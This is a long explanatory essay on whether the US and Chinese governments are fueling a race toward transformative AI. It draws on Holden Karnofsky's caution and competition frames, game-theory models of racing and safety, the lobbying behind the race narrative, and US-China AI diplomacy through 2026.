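# Whether governments can avoid fueling a race toward transformative AI

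## What did Karnofsky ask of governments, and why did he fear they would fuel a race?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the companies trying to build it are in the United States and China, and both governments can help or restrain them. Some observers fear a race in which each side speeds up, or gives up safety, because it expects the other to get there first.

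On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky set out an early version of the fear that governments would fuel a race toward transformative AI. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules.

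Karnofsky expected AI to transform the world through what he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". AI that could do the work of researchers would speed up the invention of everything else, causing an explosion in productivity. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Cold Takes, 2021), he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He worried most about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Such systems might sideline humanity, or wipe it out if people got in the way.

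### Two frames

Karnofsky ranked four ways the transition to transformative AI could go, with misaligned AI as the worst. He considered "adversarial technological maturity" slightly better. In this scenario, people have kept control of their AI, but rival coalitions hold enormously powerful technology and scramble to outgrow one another. He imagined AI systems and digital people (minds that run as software) copying themselves without limit and spreading through space, so that the fastest and least careful parties soon outnumbered the rest. A single ruler might gain permanent control, and fear of that could lead others to attack first.

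Karnofsky preferred a world of negotiation and governance, in which countries plan ahead and agree on limits. For example, each country or person might have the right to create a set number of digital people within a certain region of space. He ranked reflection highest, a world in which countries coordinate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out what future they want. He took this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. He did not treat the ranking as absolute, because adversarial technological maturity could be worse than misaligned AI if power went to people who inflict suffering deliberately.

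The ranking does not depend on the talk of galaxies, which will put some readers off. Two countries with automated weapons research and no agreement between them would face much the same pressure on Earth.

The caution frame holds that the most important thing is to avoid rushing the development of transformative AI in a way that could harm everyone. People who hold this view want more trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, the conference at which scientists work to reduce the risk of war. They would resist hawkish foreign policy, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and press laboratories to think before publishing results or scaling them up. Slower development would allow more time to research misalignment and build trust.

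In the competition frame, the most important question is who develops transformative AI first. If one country develops PASTA before the others, its government will make many of the decisions about the technologies that follow, and the people at the leading laboratories will have unusual influence over them. People who hold this view may call for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up the laboratories whose leaders seem wisest. Karnofsky asked which governments were least likely to use the technology to entrench one group's power, and said he did not feel great about any of them.

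He distinguished competition, a strategy for the years before advanced AI exists, from adversarial technological maturity, a state of the world afterward. A government could race, finish long before anyone else and use its head start to prevent a scramble, but one that competed badly might make the scramble more likely.

Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that a country that built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) would not automatically dominate its rival. It would still have to turn the capability into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. But they also listed faster economic growth among the ways such AI could shift the balance between the United States and China. Their argument makes a lead of a few months less valuable, but is much less reassuring about a lead of several years.

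### Why he thought competition would win the argument

Karnofsky feared that people would drift toward the competition frame for poor reasons, most of them psychological. He thought people get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about preventing a disaster that nobody intended and that would hurt everyone, and that they are too sure who the good guys are. The fear of falling behind a frightening rival is also visceral, while the loss of a good long-run future is abstract. Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction too, so anyone who warns about it risks seeming to describe *The Terminator*.

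Karnofsky feared that governments would fuel a race partly because speeding up a favored country's or company's AI is much more lucrative and exciting than being cautious.

Karnofsky gave no data for any of this, and it is best read as an experienced observer's guess about how people behave. Still, whether the problem comes from psychology or incentives affects what a government could do about it. Briefings and better-informed staff can correct a misjudgment about risk, but they don't change the incentives against caution.

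Karnofsky nevertheless put "serious weight on both frames" and would not say which mattered more. He said the first question to settle was how hard alignment is, meaning the technical problem of building AI that does not end up with harmful goals of its own. If alignment takes many years of unhurried work, whoever wins a rushed contest will have a misaligned AI, so it hardly matters who wins. If alignment is easy, the first country to build advanced AI will probably be able to use it as it likes, which makes it very important which country that is.

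Experts disagreed too much to settle the question for Karnofsky. He cited an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent. He thought this range was representative of the field. He was also unsure how soon and how abruptly transformative AI would arrive, and whether it would be better for governments or private companies to build it.

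A large public investment in AI may help if alignment is easy and do grave harm if it is hard, so a compromise is a poor response to this sort of doubt. Karnofsky instead looked for steps that would help in either case, such as alignment research and work toward governments with better values. He took the same approach when he considered what governments themselves should do.

### What he asked governments to do

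In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, Karnofsky published his advice to governments, mainly the United States, in the Cold Takes post *How major governments can help with the most important century*. He wrote that he was nervous about most of the ways they could get involved in AI.

Karnofsky thought nobody knew much about what the important future situations would look like, so he favored measures with limited downsides that would be useful in many possible futures. He also thought governments were "stickier" than companies, because they find it much harder to drop rules and processes that no longer make sense. Finally, he worried that governments were far too drawn to the idea of building powerful AI ahead of their rivals, and too hard to persuade that AI could endanger everyone at once and that countries might cooperate to reduce the danger.

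Karnofsky acknowledged that companies also lean toward competition, but he thought an influential person inside an AI company could often predict what it would do with a suggestion. In government, a campaign for sensible AI policy also makes AI more prominent relative to other issues, and even a very influential person can hardly predict what officials will do once they are interested. If those officials already think in terms of beating rivals, a warning about how powerful AI may become could persuade them to build it faster.

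Karnofsky's suggestions for governments were modest. He asked them to avoid premature actions, including any increase in research on making AI more capable. He also wanted them to hire and educate people who could weigh caution against competition, since he knew of few officials who were thinking seriously about the largest risks. Finally, he said countries should "avoid putting terrible people in power", which voters could help with.

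Karnofsky's main practical proposal was that governments gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. A government needed to know if a rival was close to deploying something dangerous, and knowing that no rival was close could prevent "premature and paranoid racing", though such intelligence can also increase the fear it is meant to reduce. He also proposed that agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund alignment research. Together, the two spent more than $10 billion a year. He wanted governments to keep their options open for later monitoring and regulation, and to get to know leading AI researchers and organizations before a crisis. He also wanted them to help AI companies protect themselves against even the most capable hackers, and perhaps require the companies to do so.

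Karnofsky did not include talks with rivals among his suggestions, although in the same post he described trust between the major powers as a natural aim of the caution frame and repeated the Pugwash idea. He also did not ask any government to slow its own companies. Most of his proposals would help officials understand a race, and perhaps keep them from starting one by mistake, but would give them little means of ending one.

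### The cost of waiting

Governments lose little by avoiding premature action if transformative AI is decades away. In 2021, Karnofsky forecast about an even chance that it would not arrive before 2060, which would leave governments ample time to learn before legislating. If it is likely to arrive sooner, they could lose more by waiting.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes this point against Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has also favored light rules first and stricter ones later. It grants that laws are hard to undo. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law for AI developers, until September 2025. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. A legislature that took almost three years to pass a transparency law could not be counted on to pass a binding one in less time. The same objection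 applies to Karnofsky's argument that bad rules are hard to repeal, because governments may be just as slow to write good ones.

"Keep options open" can also mean either avoiding commitments or building the means to act later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommended that governments hold off on heavy rules for now but acquire the skills and staff to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Karnofsky's calls for expert staff and foreign intelligence are already closer to the second meaning. They would help a government decide whether to slow AI down but would not give it a way to do so.

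In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about that gap, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a slowdown now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff, about 4 percent by one count at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which fits Karnofsky's point about incentives. Better-informed officials would not remove that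 pressure.

Karnofsky conceded in the 2021 Cold Takes post that someone who favors caution might still want one country to hurry now, so that it could gain a clear lead and later use that lead to work on safety. The plan works only if the lead is large, the leading country knows how large it is, and that country then slows down. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Mowshowitz does not expect those in front to be maximally reckless, but he doubts that they will often be willing to use up their whole lead.

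### A US lead and the balance of power

Karnofsky took up a version of this plan after he joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin raised the criticism that Anthropic was too aggressive toward China. Karnofsky declined to discuss the company's tone, but he called the goal of keeping a US lead in AI "legit". He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and co-founder.

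Karnofsky wanted democratic countries to lead because he favors democratic government. He also thought a lead might make an agreement easier. If two countries are nearly level and both promise to slow down, the one that cheats could win, so each has reason to suspect the other. A country far ahead could offer a deal from a position of strength, and a rival that cheated would still have a long way to catch up. He also thought the United States probably had more people working on AI who worried about safety, though he acknowledged that this could change.

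The bargain looks less attractive to the country that is behind, which would have to give up its chance of catching up and trust the leader not to use the pause to pull further ahead. Karnofsky did not say how the leader could make its promise believable.

Wiblin was nervous about a policy of gaining a lead and then crushing China, because he thought it would make a preemptive war substantially more likely. Karnofsky rejected that policy, saying he would not be excited about a lead whose purpose was to take over the world and impose American values on it. He had sometimes wondered whether it would be better to announce the goal of getting through the arrival of advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power. Countries might find that easier to agree on, and different coalitions could go on living in different ways. He did not claim it was the best possible outcome.

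The two aims are in tension. If AI brings as much power as Karnofsky expects, a large American lead would itself change the balance of power, and preserving the balance would require the United States not to use much of what it had gained. He also argued in the interview that the race is not a coordination failure, because many of the players do not want to slow down at all. Yet he saw no way to make the risk low without government policy, and he thought that high assurance of safety would require ending the race and applying the same rules to everyone.

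His employer, Anthropic, has since argued from both frames. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, and warned that the time to set the terms of the competition was limited. In July, the company endorsed its employees' request for tools to pace AI development. A company can hold both positions if it wants a lead first and a negotiated slowdown later, but officials in Beijing would see it pursue the lead well before they saw any evidence of the slowdown.

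## Can treating AI as a race bring one about?

A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, even if the rival has no plan to. Whether that reason is strong enough to start a race depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Two models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, specify fairly precisely the conditions under which a race would start.

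### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

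How much the teams mind losing also matters. Armstrong and colleagues called this enmity, or *e*. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader settles on a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team and *s* cannot rise above 1.

The formula comes from the second team's incentive to overtake the leader. To win, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so its chance of success is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk, which happens when *s* falls to Δ / *e*.

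Suppose *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.1. The leader's safety is then 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. If the leader tried to hold its safety at 0.5, the second team could cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win the race, with almost a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the risk of disaster falls to 20 percent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 80 percent for the small lead and to zero for the large one.

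These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure a national lead in units of precaution. The model also assumes that complete precautions work, which they may not if alignment is still unsolved. Still, in the model, governments can reduce the danger through a larger lead or less enmity, though pursuing a lead can easily increase enmity.

### When two states would pause

In the first model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They modeled two states that can each race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task) or pause. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They based this figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, so it is best treated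 as an assumption.

Four quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes all. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set to 1. The fourth quantity is uncertainty, *σ*, about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less sure the leader is of winning.

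A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

Here *s* is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85. *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy, and *B*, which equals (1 − *s*) / *σ*, is the boost a state gets from racing. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with *σ* = 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and *P* is 0.5, so the right-hand side is about 1.6. Each state will join a pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. A similar formula gives a much higher threshold, about 8.9, for a state to pause even while its rival races.

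The model has four possible outcomes. The examples in the table keep *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1.

| Outcome | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Even match, *C* above 8.9 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | Even match, *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Preemption | Both race | Even match, *C* below 1.6 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Lead of 0.2, *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |

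A government's statements about its plans can change the outcome under Trust. Both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to, so announcing that a race has begun can start one. Under Preemption, each state races even if it is certain that the other will pause, so reassurance does not help. Under Safe Harmony, hostile speeches do not start a race, because each state would pause whatever the other did. Under Subversion, the laggard already believes that the leader will pause, and races to take advantage of it.

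The model supports Karnofsky's argument that an American lead would make a deal easier, but only if the country that is behind is frightened enough of losing control. A lead of 0.2 turns a problem of trust into a pause that both sides want if *C* is 5, but into Subversion if *C* is 3.

States' beliefs about the prize also affect whether they race. With *C* at 1.2, evenly matched states will race if they think the winner takes all. If they put the winner's advantage at 0.7, the threshold for joining a pause falls to about 0.8, and trust is then enough for them to join. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If officials in both capitals believe that, they have more reason to race, whether or not it is true.

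Roussel and colleagues treated *C* as a fact about the world and left differing beliefs about it to future work. But they think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes several countries then founded. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The public may be more worried than before, but it is much less clear that the White House is.

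### Intelligence on rivals

The best argument for Karnofsky's proposal to gather intelligence on other countries' AI is that a government without its own sources might pay to race a competitor that does not exist. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report about a 2017 pitch by Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the report, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

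Once a real rival exists, knowing more about it can increase the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither knows even its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a strong leader will cut corners too if another strong team is close behind.

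Full information can instead lower the risk when the teams are less hostile and skimping on safety gives a large advantage. If *e* is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they have full information.

All these figures are averages. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can be careful, as Karnofsky hoped, but a government cannot know in advance whether it will find a large lead or a close race. In the model, every team also learns everything at once, whereas spying usually informs one side, and the model leaves out the value of a warning that a rival is about to deploy something dangerous. Given the model, I think Karnofsky's proposal is still useful mainly as a way to learn whether a rival is racing at all. Exact, constantly updated estimates of who is ahead are riskier.

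### Who promoted the race narrative

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies and their allies spread the claim that the United States and China are already racing. Liu's article for Transformer draws on that work. The account begins in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that put the contest on a par with the space race. A year later, at a Senate hearing on the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

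Military suppliers had their own reasons to describe AI as a race. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won large government contracts. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America had to win "the AI War".

Other people came to the race narrative through fear of AI itself. After ChatGPT appeared, senior Biden officials took up the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Liu names the research organizations CSET and RAND among those who seem to have shaped the officials' thinking. Both received money from Karnofsky's former foundation, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is also Transformer's main funder. Some of its grantees may thus have had the effect on officials that he warned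 about. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* places the start of the change earlier, in 2021 and 2022, when general concern about AI misuse became concern about China in particular.

Companies have since used the narrative to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cited the danger from China when it called for tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, including to support looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that people in Washington could get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

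Karnofsky attributed the appeal of racing mostly to psychology. In this history, money and influence play a larger part. Liu accepts that some of the promoters believe what they say, though, and a company can profit from a claim that is true.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the race narrative also weakens rules at home. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race and can fix any problems afterward. Google, for example, asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found a related theme of "AI nationalism", which portrays American companies as building technology that promotes the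 country's values.

Abiri thinks a country gains very little by dropping its rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way may disappear within a year or so. He finds a partial parallel in China, which removed a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI in 2023 but kept security assessments and strict controls on content, though he admits that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial.

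His American evidence shows what companies and politicians argued more clearly than it shows that the argument determined any outcome. Companies would probably oppose costly rules even without competition from China. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law. California passed SB 53 that September.

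### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If the Chinese government were already racing to superintelligence, American talk of a race would describe the race more than cause it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States.

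China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, Transformer reports. It mainly aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. A serious state project to build AGI would require centralizing compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI, but the government has made no concerted effort to do so.

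There are also signs that China is racing toward advanced AI. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. According to Abiri, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and called on officials to master advanced chips and foundational software. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan and a Reuters report that China had told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. The travel instruction suggests somewhat more secrecy than Rendall and colleagues allow for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful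 of companies and the other between the superpowers.

Alibaba's roadmap is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but it does not commit the state. Xi's remarks show that the state wants to be strong in AI and depend less on foreigners, but it could want both without caring about superintelligence. The absence of a superintelligence program from public plans is only weak evidence against one, because a secret program would not appear in them. The lack of centralized compute is stronger evidence, since a project on that scale would be hard to hide. On balance, China is competing hard in AI, but the public record does not show its government racing to superintelligence. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that the competition is real but that Washington's picture of a decisive contest for AGI needs closer examination.

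Rendall and colleagues fear that China could start racing if it came to believe the American story that a race is under way. There is little direct evidence of this so far. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes how talk of a race in one country could strengthen the view of AI as a competition in another.

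### Players who want to race

Trust can only restrain developers who would slow down if others did, and Karnofsky thinks too many would not. He told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would celebrate their better chance of winning and find it easier to recruit. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears left the field. Some developers do not believe in the risks, and he suspected that others would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history.

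In Roussel and colleagues' terms, such people put *C* so low that they would race against a rival they knew had paused. But Karnofsky's thought experiment is about worried people leaving on their own, not an agreement among the leading companies. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace 2026) questions whether such an agreement is as hard as people suppose. Grace notes that four of the people apparently giving in to arms-race pressure also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. People who believe that might at least consider an agreement.

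If Karnofsky is right about the rest, meetings between scientists and promises of restraint will not be enough, because the least worried developers will carry on. Binding rules can reach these developers because a company that does not fear AI may still fear losing its right to sell it, and a government can impose that penalty without convincing anyone of the danger. *The three main doctrines* quotes the view that the race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. If so, the US government could bind most of the racers by itself, which makes it especially harmful to use the race narrative against domestic rules.

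No authority can impose rules on Washington and Beijing. If both governments fear losing control of AI, they still have to trust each other, and an agreement with inspections could help. If one does not share that fear, it has little reason to sign, and the other's restraint may just give it a chance to catch up.

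## What have Washington and Beijing done since 2023?

In the autumn of 2023, both governments treated advanced AI partly as a shared danger. In October, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to stay under human control and objected to blocs that keep other countries from developing it. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. The order restrained development only slightly. Officials could not use it to stop a release, and other parts promoted AI research and made it easier for foreign experts to work in the United States.

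Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and keep meeting, but accepted no limit on what anyone could build.

At their summit in California that November, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House tied the talks to the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI beside subjects such as counter-narcotics. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and both sides called the meeting constructive, China Daily reported. They issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions.

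In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that detect an attack or advise a commander, and it includes no way to check that either side complies.

Three days after the Lima meeting, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official US body that can only advise Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this proposal, the first of its recommendations, Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give AI its highest priority for supplies.

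### The race becomes policy

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he signed a new one that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, at the Paris AI summit, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance said there that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

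The White House published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, that July. Most of its more than 90 proposed measures would speed development by cutting regulation, building data centers and exporting American technology. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It does not describe the prize as being first to superintelligence. A government can pursue those benefits without believing that the race has a single finish line, although a rival may not notice the difference. The plan also recommends research on interpreting and controlling AI, and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

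In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which comes closer to the race Karnofsky feared. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. This is a government program to build part of what Karnofsky called PASTA. Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and placed it in a "race for global technology dominance". The order does not name AGI as a goal and makes the work depend on funding from Congress, so it was a smaller step than the commission wanted. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, again citing a race with adversaries.

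China's main policies in 2025 aimed to move quickly on AI while pursuing diplomacy. Three days after the American action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. The plan calls for risk assessments, shared safety standards and help for poorer countries, but it is not binding on any country.

The State Council's AI Plus policy followed in August. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The first of its six priority areas is science, where it calls for AI to speed up discovery. Both governments therefore want AI to do more research, though only the American one described this as a race.

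The talks that began in Geneva had no second round in Biden's last eight months, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the second Trump administration never put one on the agenda. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

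### The Beijing summit and the postponed order

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry, however, announced on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no date or agenda.

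In interviews, Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on AI guardrails, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the United States on the subject, promised a "protocol" of best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Such a protocol would restrain third parties but not limit what either government could build. Bessent also said the United States could hold such talks because it was in the lead, which is close to Karnofsky's argument that a lead makes a deal easier.

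China had its own reasons to talk. Anthropic had recently given a small number of organizations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that Chinese networks would be exposed to tools Chinese firms could not use. She thought this gave Beijing an incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication. She also expected Beijing to speed up development of its own AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

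Mythos worried Washington too, and the White House drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily share new models with the government before release. It invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on May 21, six days after Trump left Beijing. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the event about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also gives the lead over China as the reason.

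On June 2, after a twelve-day delay, the White House issued a version of the order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies may decline, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Biden's order had at least made reporting compulsory.

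This is one of the clearest cases in which seeing AI as a race affected a particular decision. The president gave the race as his reason for delaying a measure that companies could ignore. But he did release an order in the end, so fear of losing a lead did not outweigh every other concern. The Information reported that a more ambitious plan, a draft order for a self-regulatory body for the companies that build the most advanced models, stalled after officials circulated it.

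### A slowdown refused and a dialogue agreed

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing to build superintelligence and risking people's lives. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

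Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Karnofsky had worried that officials would not be receptive to warnings about this shared danger, and suspicion that the people giving them are helping a rival country is one more reason they might not be. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Trump as seeing AI mainly as a contest with China and wanting as little regulation as possible.

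The two governments nevertheless kept preparing to talk. After China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, Chinese commentators argued that the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. Their explanation differed from Bessent's. On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

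On September 24, the day of the summit talks, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi was open to safeguards and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he also called for the two countries to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, a request that was also a complaint about American technology restrictions.

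At the summit, the governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This time both published the terms, and the texts nearly match. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's new name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is therefore about AI of any kind, and neither text commits either government to discuss systems far more capable than people.

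An exchange of views does not require either side to change anything. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November it still had not been made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

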